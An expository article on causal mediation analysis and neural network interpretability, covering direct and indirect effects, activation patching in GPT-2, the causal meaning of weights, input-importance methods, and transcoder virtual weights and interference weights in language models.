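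Robins and Greenland showed that when an exposure and a mediator interact, even a trial that assigns both at random cannot separate the direct effect from the indirect one. To see why, suppose that in each of two groups, half the patients would take aspirin if they weren't given a certain drug, all of them would take it if they were, and nobody recovers without the drug. The drug cures patients in group A if their aspirin intake is the same as it would have been without the drug, and patients in group B if it is different.

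Suppose experimenters give everybody the drug and assign aspirin at random. In both groups, half of the patients who get aspirin recover, and so do half of those who don't. If the experimenters give everybody the drug but don't control aspirin use, half of each group recovers again. Experimenters can't tell the groups apart with experiments of this kind. But if each patient took the drug and only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it, everybody in group A would recover and nobody in group B would, so the natural direct effect is 100% in group A and 0% in group B.

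Pearl needs an extra assumption to calculate natural effects from data. Among people with the same measured background, the response to treatment at a given level of the mediator must be statistically independent of the level the mediator would have had without treatment. Groups A and B both violate this assumption. Robins and Richardson point out that no experiment on the treatment and the mediator can test it. Naimi (2014) reviews the dispute over such "cross-world" assumptions, which link what happens to a person under treatment with what would have happened without it.

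Robins and Richardson also describe an experiment that would work. Researchers would withhold the treatment, record the mediator, return every subject to their earlier state, and then give the treatment while setting the mediator to the recorded value. They note that such a return is usually impossible, for example if the outcome is death.

Returning a neural network to its earlier state only requires running the program again. A researcher runs the network on the original input and stores the mediator's activation, then runs it on the changed input and overwrites the mediator with the stored value. The output is exactly Y(1, M(0)). Swapping the two inputs gives Y(0, M(1)), and ordinary runs on each input give Y(0, M(0)) and Y(1, M(1)). If the program uses random numbers, the researcher has to keep those the same across runs.

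The results are exact for the inputs tested, but an average over all possible prompts has to be estimated from a sample. An exact result can also come from a mixed state that never occurs without an intervention, such as X = 1 with M = 0 in the two-equation example.

### Mediation analysis in language models

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these definitions to language models. It studied gender bias, mainly in versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After the words "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. The total effect, measured as the proportional change in this ratio, was about 93.

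Each neuron or attention head could then serve as a mediator. Vig and colleagues found the natural direct effect by changing the word while holding the mediator at its value from the original sentence. They found the natural indirect effect by keeping the original sentence but setting the mediator to its value from the changed sentence.

For attention heads, they used sentences about two people in which they changed "she" to "he". The direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear. They also found that a head's indirect effect was usually similar whether the rest of the model processed the original or the changed sentence, as expected if there is little interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this to the small difference between the sentences. Changing one pronoun only slightly changes the activations in the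 head and the rest of the network, which limits the interaction.

The effects of single neurons did not add up in this way. In the small version of GPT-2, the separate indirect effects of all the neurons summed to 4.0, while changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another's effects. Some of the gap could come from the measure, because changes that add in logits multiply a ratio of probabilities. If each of two changes triples the ratio, each has a proportional effect of 2, but together they multiply it by nine, which is an effect of 8.

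Additivity is much less reliable for prompts that differ more. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured each head's indirect effect twice, once with the rest of the model running on the original prompt and once with it running on the comparison prompt. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. In another task, the model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and the comparison prompt had no repeated name. The correlation on that task fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

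The two measurements differed greatly for one head in the small version. Inserting the head's original activation into the run on the comparison prompt raised the output measure, the gap between the logits of two names, by 2.58. Replacing the same activation in the original run lowered the gap by only 0.29.

Papers use the name "natural indirect effect" for both measurements. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) keeps the original prompt and sets a neuron to the value it takes under the changed prompt, as Vig and colleagues did. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) instead changes the prompt and compares the output with and without the neuron held at its original value. In the example Y = X × M, the first version gives 0 and the second gives 1. Only the second, added to the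 natural direct effect, always gives the total effect.

### Two meanings of a neuron's indirect effect

A more basic confusion is about which variable is the cause. Vig and colleagues treat a change in the input as the cause and the neuron as the mediator, so a neuron's "indirect effect" is the effect the input has *through* that neuron. McGrath and colleagues instead treat the unit as the cause, so its indirect effect is the part of its own effect that passes through later units.

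A linear example separates the two meanings. Let the input x feed a neuron h = 2x, let h feed a later unit g = 3h, and let the output be y = 5x + h + g. When x goes from 0 to 1, h goes from 0 to 2 and g from 0 to 6. The effects on y are:

| | Cause x, mediator h | Cause h, mediator g |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 5 | 2 |
| Indirect effect | 2 + 6 = 8 | 6 |
| Total effect | 13 | 8 |

The "indirect effect" of h is 8 in the first usage and 6 in the second. The "direct effect" is 5 in the first usage, where it doesn't pass through h, and 2 in the second. The indirect effect of h in the first usage equals its total effect in the second. This is also true in a nonlinear network if both calculations start from the same input and make the same change to h.

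The second usage is common in work on how particular components contribute to an output. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), for example, a component's direct effect is the change in the logits when the researchers alter only the path from that component to the logits.

Papers that treat the neuron as the cause can still choose different mediators. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) uses the scale in LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model calculates its logits. The researchers set each neuron to its average activation and measured the change in the model's prediction error, first letting the scale respond (the total effect) and then holding it fixed (the direct effect). For randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For a group that the paper calls entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and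 in some cases the direct effect was a small fraction of the total.

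## Is a single weight the causal effect of one unit on another?

To measure the effects described so far, a researcher has to differentiate the network or run it several times. If a weight were the causal effect of one unit on another, the researcher could instead read that effect from the file that stores the network.

A single weight can be the causal effect of one unit on the sum entering another unit's activation function. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, differentiate this sum with respect to the activation of one earlier unit and get the weight on the connection between the two. Because the sum is linear, the weight is the rate of change for changes of any size and for any values of the other units. If connections run only between neighbouring layers, no other unit lies between the two, so the weight is both the direct and the total effect on the sum.

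A weight is an effect per unit of activation, so the amount that a unit contributes on a particular input also depends on its activation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* defines the "influence" of one unit on another as the first unit's activation times the weight. In causal terms, this is the effect of raising the first unit's activation from 0 to its current value. A unit whose activation is 0 has no influence on other units for that input, however large its weights are.

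### The slope of the activation function

The next layer receives the unit's activation, not the sum. The effect of a small change in the sending unit on this activation is the weight times the slope of the activation function at the current sum. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. If a ReLU unit is inactive, a change passed through a weight of 5 therefore has no effect on its activation, unless the change is large enough to switch the unit on. On another input, where the unit is active, the same weight has an effect of 5.

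Other functions scale the weight by an amount that varies with the sum. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its slope is steepest when the sum is 0, where it is 0.25. When the sum is 5, the slope is about 0.0066. A weight of 2 therefore has an effect of 0.5 on the activation when the sum is 0, and about 0.013 when the sum is 5.

Softmax, the formula that turns a language model's logits into probabilities, also makes outputs depend on one another. Suppose three tokens each have a probability of 1/3, and a hidden unit has a weight of 3 into the first logit and 0 into the other two. A small increase in the unit's activation raises the first probability at a rate of 2/3 and lowers each of the others at a rate of 1/3. So the unit affects the other two probabilities even though its weights into their logits are zero.

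### The scale of a hidden unit

The following two networks give the same output for every input:

- h = ReLU(2x), y = 3h
- h = ReLU(20x), y = 0.3h

With x at 1, they compare as follows:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of h | 2 | 20 |
| Output y | 6 | 6 |
| Effect on y of raising h by 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Effect on y of setting h to 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Product of the weights on the path | 6 | 6 |

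The weights from h to y differ tenfold, and each is the correct effect of raising h by 1. But raising h by 1 is a much bigger change in the first network, where 1 is half of the unit's activation, than in the second, where it is a twentieth. A hidden unit has only the scale that training happened to give it, whereas somebody chose the scale of an input such as temperature, for example degrees Celsius.

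*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes the general operation, called *positive rescaling*. It multiplies a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. The network's function stays the same because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by that number. A sigmoid doesn't have this property. For a tanh unit, reversing the signs of the bias and all incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so even the sign of a single weight is arbitrary.

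*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) gives a formula for how rescaling two hidden units changes the weight between them. The weight is multiplied by the receiving unit's scaling factor and divided by the sending unit's. If the sending unit's activation becomes ten times as large and the receiving unit's twice as large, the weight shrinks to a fifth of its original size. A non-zero weight between hidden ReLU units can therefore have any size without a change in the network's function, but rescaling can't change the weight's sign or make a zero weight non-zero.

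This undermines the common practice of interpreting a unit by its largest incoming weights. If two weights come from different hidden units, their ratio depends on the scales of those units. If they come from the network's inputs, rescaling hidden units can't change their ratio, but it still depends on the scales on which the inputs were recorded. This is why Pizarroso and colleagues advise users to normalise the inputs.

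Path products don't have this problem. Any path that enters a hidden unit also leaves it, so the multiplication and the division cancel. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) argues for describing networks by quantities that rescaling doesn't change. Another remedy is to multiply each outgoing weight by how much the hidden unit typically varies across a dataset. In the example, h varies ten times as much in the second network, which offsets the smaller weight.

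### What the function determines about the weights

Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their weights and biases, also leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called *permutation symmetry*. Reordering changes the units' labels but none of the effects inside the network, so it matters mainly when comparing two networks. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orderings, and the weight from unit 3 to unit 7 in one network may correspond to a weight between two different units in another.

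A network's weights are *identifiable* if the only ways to change them without changing the network's function are to rescale or permute the hidden units. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that identifiable weights exist for every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. These weights fill a region of the space of possible weight settings, so slightly changing all the weights of a network in the region's interior gives another identifiable network. Earlier results covered narrower classes, such as networks whose layers never get wider from input to output.

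The proof also gives the number of independent ways to vary the function by adjusting the weights and biases. This equals the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one free scale. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine weights and biases, so its function can vary in seven independent ways.

The theorem doesn't imply that any particular trained network is identifiable, and some clearly aren't. For example, if two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), outgoing weights of 1 and 5 give the same function as 3 and 3. Grillo and Montúfar show that in a network with one hidden layer, the function determines how sharply it bends at the boundary where a unit switches on. This sharpness is the unit's outgoing weight times the length of its vector of incoming weights, summed over all units that share the boundary.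 Here the sum is 6, and it can be split between the two units in any way.

One of those two units is redundant, but the ambiguity can also occur without redundant units. Grillo and Montúfar also constructed a region of networks from which no unit can be removed without changing the function, but whose weights can still vary continuously while the function stays the same, in ways that rescaling doesn't explain. A weight in such a network is still an exact effect within the running program, but no one could work it out from the network's outputs, even with unlimited inputs to try.

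### A weight as an effect and a weight as a cause

So far the cause has been an activation, and the weight has been the size of its effect. A researcher can also treat the weight as the cause and ask what would happen if it were different. For a single connection, the contribution to the sum is z = w × a, where w is the weight and a is the earlier unit's activation. The derivative of z with respect to a is w, and the derivative with respect to w is a, so each is the size of the other's effect on z.

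The *delta rule*, an early training method, changes a weight by the learning rate times the error times the activation of the sending unit, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The activation is in the formula because it is the derivative of the sum with respect to the weight, which is how much a change in the weight affects the sum. If the activation is 0, the weight had no effect on that example, and the rule does not change it.

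Over a longer path, the two readings can give opposite results. If an input of 1 passes through weights of 2, 3 and 0.1 in turn, with every unit active and no biases, the output is 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6.

| Weight | Effect of the earlier unit on the next | Change in output per unit change in the weight | Change in output if the weight is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
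| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 | −0.6 |

The output's sensitivity to a weight is the input times the product of the other weights on the path. The output is therefore most sensitive to small changes in the smallest weight, 0.1, even though that connection transmits the least per unit of activation. Removing any one of the three connections has the same effect, because each removal breaks the only path.

Backpropagation computes sensitivities of this kind for the prediction error, but they are a poor guide to how much a connection contributes to what the network does now. Changing a weight can also alter the network's response to every input, whereas overriding an activation affects only one run.

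### An experiment that intervened on weights

In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) developed a method of intervening on weights, which they compared to switches in a physical system, and applied it to image classifiers. For one unit at a time, they set the weights on its outgoing connections to zero, or multiplied them by a fraction, and measured the change in the network's output before softmax.

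The method works backwards from one class, such as the digit 3. It first cuts the connections from each unit in the last hidden layer to that class, then uses a z-test with a 5% threshold to check whether the average change in the class's score across many images differs from zero. A unit counts as necessary if cutting its connections significantly lowers the score, and as a distraction if cutting them raises it. The necessary units then become the targets for the layer before, where the method cuts only the connections that lead to them. The result is a graph of the units that matter for the class.

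Ahmad and colleagues tested LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and four larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. To check whether the graphs depended on the strength of the intervention, they repeated the procedure 1,000 times, reducing the weights to between about 1% and 50% of their trained values. Between 98% and 100% of the units in the graphs appeared every time. In the ImageNet networks, masking the highest-ranked units for a class (fewer than 20% of the units) drastically reduced accuracy on that class.

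They also turned the graphs into maps showing which parts of an image mattered, and compared these with maps from standard methods. Adding noise to the image changed their maps the least. In a test of how well the maps predicted the effect of removing parts of the image, their method beat most of the others on LeNet and roughly matched the best.

Despite the method's description, its results are about units rather than single weights. Halving all of a unit's outgoing weights has the same effect on the next layer as halving the unit's activation, and setting them all to zero ablates the unit. When the method cuts only some of the connections, it measures the effect through those connections, and later layers are not held fixed. The sizes of the weights affect the ranking only through their effect on the output.

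The significance test is weaker evidence than the masking experiment. With enough images, a z-test can detect an effect too small to matter. Without a correction for multiple tests, a 5% threshold would also flag about four of the 84 units in LeNet's last hidden layer even if none had an effect. The masking experiment used separate test images and measured accuracy directly. However, a drop in accuracy is most informative when compared with the drop from masking the same number of randomly chosen units.

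### Ranking inputs by their weights

Ecologists who used small neural networks for prediction wanted to know which inputs mattered. Two methods were meant to show this from the weights alone. G. David Garson published the first in 1991, and Julian Olden and Donald Jackson proposed the other, the *connection weight approach*, in 2002.

Olden's and Garson's methods both apply to a network with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit, both multiply the weight from the input by the weight to the output. Olden's method adds these path products with their signs. Garson's method converts their absolute values into shares, so it gives no direction. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020) gives a formula for Garson's method that divides each product by the total for its hidden unit before adding the shares. The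 outgoing weight then cancels, so a hidden unit with almost no connection to the output counts as much as any other. Pizarroso and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by scaling only at the end.

Take a network with two inputs:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- y = 3h₁ − 3h₂

The two methods give the numbers in the first two rows below. The other rows give the actual derivatives of the output.

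| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Garson's share (both versions) | 67% | 33% |
| Olden's sum | 2 × 3 + 2 × (−3) = 0 | 1 × 3 + (−1) × (−3) = 6 |
| Effect when both units are active | 0 | 6 |
| Effect when only h₁ is active | 6 | 3 |
| Effect when only h₂ is active | −6 | 3 |
| Effect when neither is active | 0 | 0 |

When both hidden units are active, Olden's sum is right, and Garson's method assigns most of the importance to an input with no effect. When only one unit is active, x₁ has twice the effect of x₂, and Olden's sum of 0 is badly wrong. The true derivative multiplies each path product by the slope of the hidden unit on that path, while Olden's method in effect sets every slope to 1. Mendez and colleagues note that if the activation functions are linear, which makes the slopes constant, the sums are the coefficients of a linear regression.

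Simulations haven't settled which method is better. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, generated data from known relationships, so they knew each input's true importance. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for Olden's connection weight method and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. Garson's method, the most widely used in ecology, did worst. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most such comparisons shared methodological flaws and ran a new simulation, in which Garson's method was preferable to Olden's for every sample.

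The two results may be compatible, because a simulation can favour either method depending on the relationships it includes. Signed sums should do well when each input pushes the output in one direction, and badly when an input's effect changes sign, because its products can then cancel. Garson's absolute values can't cancel, which helps when an effect changes sign but hurts when it doesn't.

An example from Pizarroso and colleagues shows why no single signed number can describe an effect that changes direction. They trained a network on data in which Y = X₁² − 0.5X₂ plus noise, and a third input was unrelated to Y. Across the data, the network's derivative with respect to X₂ averaged −0.49 and hardly varied. The derivative with respect to X₁ averaged −0.005, about the same as for the irrelevant input, but its standard deviation was 1.95, against 0.03 for the irrelevant input. Raising X₁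 increases Y when X₁ is positive and decreases it when X₁ is negative, so its average effect is close to zero even though Y depends heavily on it.

Weight products can also differ between networks that compute the same thing. The networks y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and y = ReLU(x + 100) − 100 both output x when x is above −100, so the effect of x on y is 1 in both. Olden's sum is 1 for the second network but 2 for the first, where it counts two paths that are never active together. The CRAN guide to an R package for both methods warns users not to compare Olden's values between models.

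Derivatives depend only on the function, so they avoid this problem. Pizarroso and colleagues trained 50 networks from different random starting weights at each of three sizes, with 1, 10 and 20 hidden units. Once the networks had enough hidden units to predict well, their average derivatives hardly differed. Calculating derivatives takes longer than multiplying weights because it requires running the network on data. But data are needed to determine which hidden units are active, and therefore which path products count.

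## Can the computation of a language model be read from its weights?

In the small networks that ecologists used, the weights connected named inputs and outputs, such as temperature or the abundance of a species. In a language model, the weights from a token soon lead to thousands of hidden units that nobody has named. Researchers can rewrite the weights as connections between units that people can name, and some of these connections make sense. But this also produces many large weights that do nothing useful, and so far researchers have had to run the model on data to distinguish them from the connections that make sense.

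### Superposition

Many neurons in a language model are *polysemantic*, meaning that each is active on several unrelated kinds of text. A weight between two such neurons may matter for one kind of text and be irrelevant to the rest, so it has no single meaning. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in the space of activations, one for each concept.

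Two dimensions can hold three concepts in this way if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, the network takes the inner product of the activations with that concept's direction (it multiplies matching entries and adds the products). If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 1, each reads only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well when few concepts are present at once, which is plausible for text because a passage is rarely about, say, frisbee, French grammar and tax law together.

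Some researchers think neurons could be a workable place to start. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the units of *sparse autoencoders*, a popular tool for separating overlapping concepts. Most attempts to read weights still begin by replacing the neurons with other units.

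### Transcoders and virtual weights

A *transcoder* is a wide substitute for an MLP layer. Researchers train it to predict the layer's output from its input, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero on any given token. These units are called *features*. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single thing, which they identify by looking at the texts that activate it most. Every feature has an *encoder vector*, the weights through which it reads the residual stream, and a *decoder vector*, which is multiplied by the feature's activation and added to the stream.

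The connection between an earlier and a later feature is a *virtual weight*, the inner product of the earlier feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. If the decoder vector is (2, 1, 0) and the encoder vector is (3, −1, 4), the virtual weight is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) + 0 × 4 = 5. Raising the earlier feature's activation by 1 then adds 5 to the sum entering the later feature. No single parameter of the model stores this number, but like an ordinary weight, it measures the direct causal effect of one unit on another unit's input.

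In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) calculated virtual weights for two Anthropic models, a small 18-layer transformer and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used *cross-layer* transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and every later one. The virtual weight between two features therefore uses the sum of the source feature's decoder vectors for all the layers before the target feature reads the residual stream.

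A virtual weight covers only the direct route between two features, along the residual stream. The first feature can also affect the second through other features in between, or through attention heads that carry its output to a later token position. Ameisen and colleagues focus on the direct route because its weight is the same for every input. The strength of the route through attention depends on where the heads attend, which changes from prompt to prompt.

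### Large weights between features that never meet

Superposition also affects the virtual weights. In the example with three directions, a feature that writes along the first direction has a virtual weight of −0.5 to any feature that reads along the second or third, whether or not the connection is useful. When millions of features share one residual stream, nearly every feature has some connection to every later one. A virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour is called an *interference weight*.

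Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights lead to features with no clear relation to games. If two features are never active on the same text, a large weight between them is still a correct coefficient, but the effect it describes never occurs.

Their remedy multiplies each virtual weight V by a statistic of how the features behave on real text. With a for the source feature's activation and b for the target's, they define two corrected weights:

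- expected residual attribution (ERA) = V × average of a, counting a as 0 wherever the target is inactive
- target-weighted ERA (TWERA) = V × average of (a × b) ÷ average of b

Suppose the source has an activation of 2 on 1% of tokens. It has a virtual weight of 5 to one feature, but the two are never active on the same token, so the ERA and TWERA of that connection are both 0. It has a virtual weight of 1 to a second feature, which has an activation of 1 on 1% of tokens. The source is active on half of those tokens, so this connection has an ERA of 1 × 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 and a TWERA of 1 × 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1.

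The game feature's connections look much more sensible when ranked by TWERA. The unrelated ones mostly disappear, while links to an "ultimate frisbee" feature and another game-name feature stay near the top. However, some tiny virtual weights get high scores because their features are so often active together, so the ranking depends heavily on coactivation statistics and less on the weights. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If a strong negative weight keeps its target inactive whenever the source is active, the two are never active together and the connection scores 0, however important it is.

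Another way to reduce interference is to study fewer features at once. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features had an obvious interpretation. Some features detect one of the numbers being added and feed "lookup table" features. One lookup table feature detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and raises the outputs ending in 5. Other features track only the approximate size of the answer. In this case the researchers could read how the model adds from the uncorrected weights, but only after using data to choose the features.

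Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested the correction by intervention. They trained cross-layer transcoders on three vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. For each of 50 randomly chosen types of object, they ranked the features upstream of the answer, set the top ten to their average activations and measured the accuracy of the model's classifications:

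| Ranking used to choose the ten features | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random choice | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Frequency of joint activation alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Virtual weights alone | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Virtual weights × frequency | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In all three models, features selected using the virtual weights alone mattered more than random ones, and combining the weights with the frequencies worked best. The differences for DINO are small, though, given that ablating random features *raised* CLIP's accuracy by six points. The selection also partly relied on data in every case, because the search started from the features most active on images of the object.

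### One layer, 331 million virtual weights

These tests check whether a group of features matters, which is weaker than showing that a particular weight is interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the effects of individual virtual weights in a transformer small enough to make this feasible. The model has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation step, so each virtual weight is the same on every input.

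They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features and multiplied out the weight matrices to get an explicit connection for every pair of units. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary and the 1,024 possible positions in a text:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits through attention heads | 83.9 million |
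| Inputs to features through attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs, which determine where heads attend | 104.9 million |

The weights total about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Training could not set all these weights independently. For example, the 21 million connections from inputs to logits come from only about 2.1 million trained parameters, so when training gets some of them right, the others take whatever values result.

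The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Three routes contribute to this prediction, and none ranks "E" first. The direct route from the current token and its position gives the highest score to "Mrs", the attention route to "ely", and the MLP route to "ATION". But "E" scores fairly well on all three and has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

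The largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set. Training would not favor this weight if it could set each virtual weight separately.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. *Effectiveness* is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, in either direction. They estimate the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w into the logit of one token, the estimate is

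effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s² × p × (1 − p)

where s is the source's activation and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. A large weight can have almost no effectiveness if its target is always implausible when its source is active. With s at 1, a weight of 4 into a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0008. A weight of 1 into a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, a hundred times as much.

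*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers ablate the weight. The loss, or training error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, measured in *nats*. A weight is harmful if removing it lowers the loss.

The same weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. For example, if a weight of 1 connects an active source to a token with a probability of 0.1, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.935 nats when that token comes next. When another token comes next, removing it lowers the loss by 0.065 nats, because the weight was taking probability away from the correct token. This weight helps overall only if its target comes next more than about 6.5% of the time. For "IN" and "utions", the target comes next 0% of the time, so the weight does harm whenever it has any effect.

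The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little harm because it is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked those weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" was no longer near the top and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". The other leading tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters.

A feature's largest weights are sometimes helpful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to a Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, which are helpful predictions. Another responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights lead to Arabic script. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so it was impossible to tell them apart by size.

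Effectiveness was a better but imperfect guide to whether a weight was helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and in each of the six groups the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Training should produce roughly this pattern, because it pushes strongly to correct a harmful weight only if the weight affects the output.

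One feature also shows how a true direct effect can mislead. It is active on line breaks in computer code, but its weight from the line-break token is small, and its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which wrongly suggests that it tracks position. Position has little total effect because it also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. When the direct contribution rises by 1, the contribution through attention falls by about 0.99. The feature distinguishes line breaks from other white space through inhibition. Attention sends it a similar signal on both, and strong negative weights from the other white-space tokens cancel that signal on those tokens.

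### How many weights can go?

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The complete model has a loss of about 3.4 nats on new text.

| Share removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

Removing the smallest weights first was far more damaging than removing the least effective ones first. Even ranking by effectiveness left tens of millions of weights to explain in a one-layer model. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, made the predictions much worse.

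A better ranking probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so a model that kept every helpful weight would still be dense. Aiming to keep only 90% of the total helpfulness looks more promising, because about 2.4% of the sampled weights accounted for that much. But 2.4% of all the virtual weights is still about 8 million, and removing the others together could have effects that the separate measurements don't predict.

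*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem of joint removal in a toy model where the right answer is known. The model must learn a sparse set of connections between 128 inputs and 128 outputs through only 16 hidden units. It has 16,384 virtual weights between inputs and outputs, many of them interference. The method learns a score for each virtual weight instead of ablating them one at a time. At every training step, it picks a random number of weights to keep, weakens the ones with lower scores and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss.

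The learned scores identified the true connections far better than virtual weight size, ERA or TWERA did. Keeping only the weights with the highest scores gave a lower loss than keeping them all, as expected if the rest were harmful. However, the method still needs data to learn which weights matter, and a toy model with known true connections is a much easier case than a language model, where nobody knows them.

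### Descriptions from weights, with a check

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has the more modest goal of describing what activates each transcoder feature without searching a large body of text. Its method, WeightLens, calculates the weight from every token in the vocabulary to the feature and keeps the tokens whose weights are at least four standard deviations from the average. It also finds the earlier features with unusually large weights to this one and adds the tokens that describe them. Finally, it runs the model on these candidate tokens and discards any that don't activate the feature.

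The last step is an experiment, so the method doesn't rely on weights alone. The experiment is needed because the first steps assume that an unusually large weight is meaningful. Turner and colleagues found that assumption unreliable. The "utions" weight, for example, would count as meaningful if judged only by its size.

WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. In a comparison on Gemma, its descriptions were about as good as or better than ones based on large collections of text at naming something that would activate the feature. They were worse at identifying everything that would activate it. For example, a feature might respond to a certain word and also to a pattern of several words that the method can't detect.

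The remaining features mostly depend on context. They were most common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where attention has already combined information from many tokens. In Gemma's later layers, some features again followed simple rules visible in the weights. For example, one feature responds to "apologize" and promotes "for". Golimblevskaia and colleagues also developed a method for context-dependent features, but it traces the features' activity on text.

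### A better set of units

Turner and colleagues say that millions of their weights remain because of the choice of units. The same computation can need many connections between one set of units and few between another. Suppose that each of 1,000 tokens that can end a word raises the logits of 1,000 tokens that can begin one. Written as connections between tokens, this rule takes a million weights, all of them helpful. With one intermediate unit for "a word has just ended", it takes 2,000. Deleting weights from the longer version cannot produce the shorter one, because the shorter one has an extra unit.

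*Parameter decomposition* looks for new units in the weights themselves. It splits a network's weight matrices into a sum of simpler components. A small example is the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), which is the sum of two others:

- rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which respond to the sum of the two inputs
- rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which respond to the difference between them

None of the four original weights corresponds to either job. When the two inputs are equal, the second component contributes nothing, so ablating it does not change the output.

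Turner and colleagues summarise the main methods. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition looks for components that add up to the original weights. It tries to make each component as simple as possible and to need as few as possible on any one input. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition also uses simple components, and estimates how much each one matters by ablating them at random. Researchers have extended this second method to small transformers, including GPT-2.

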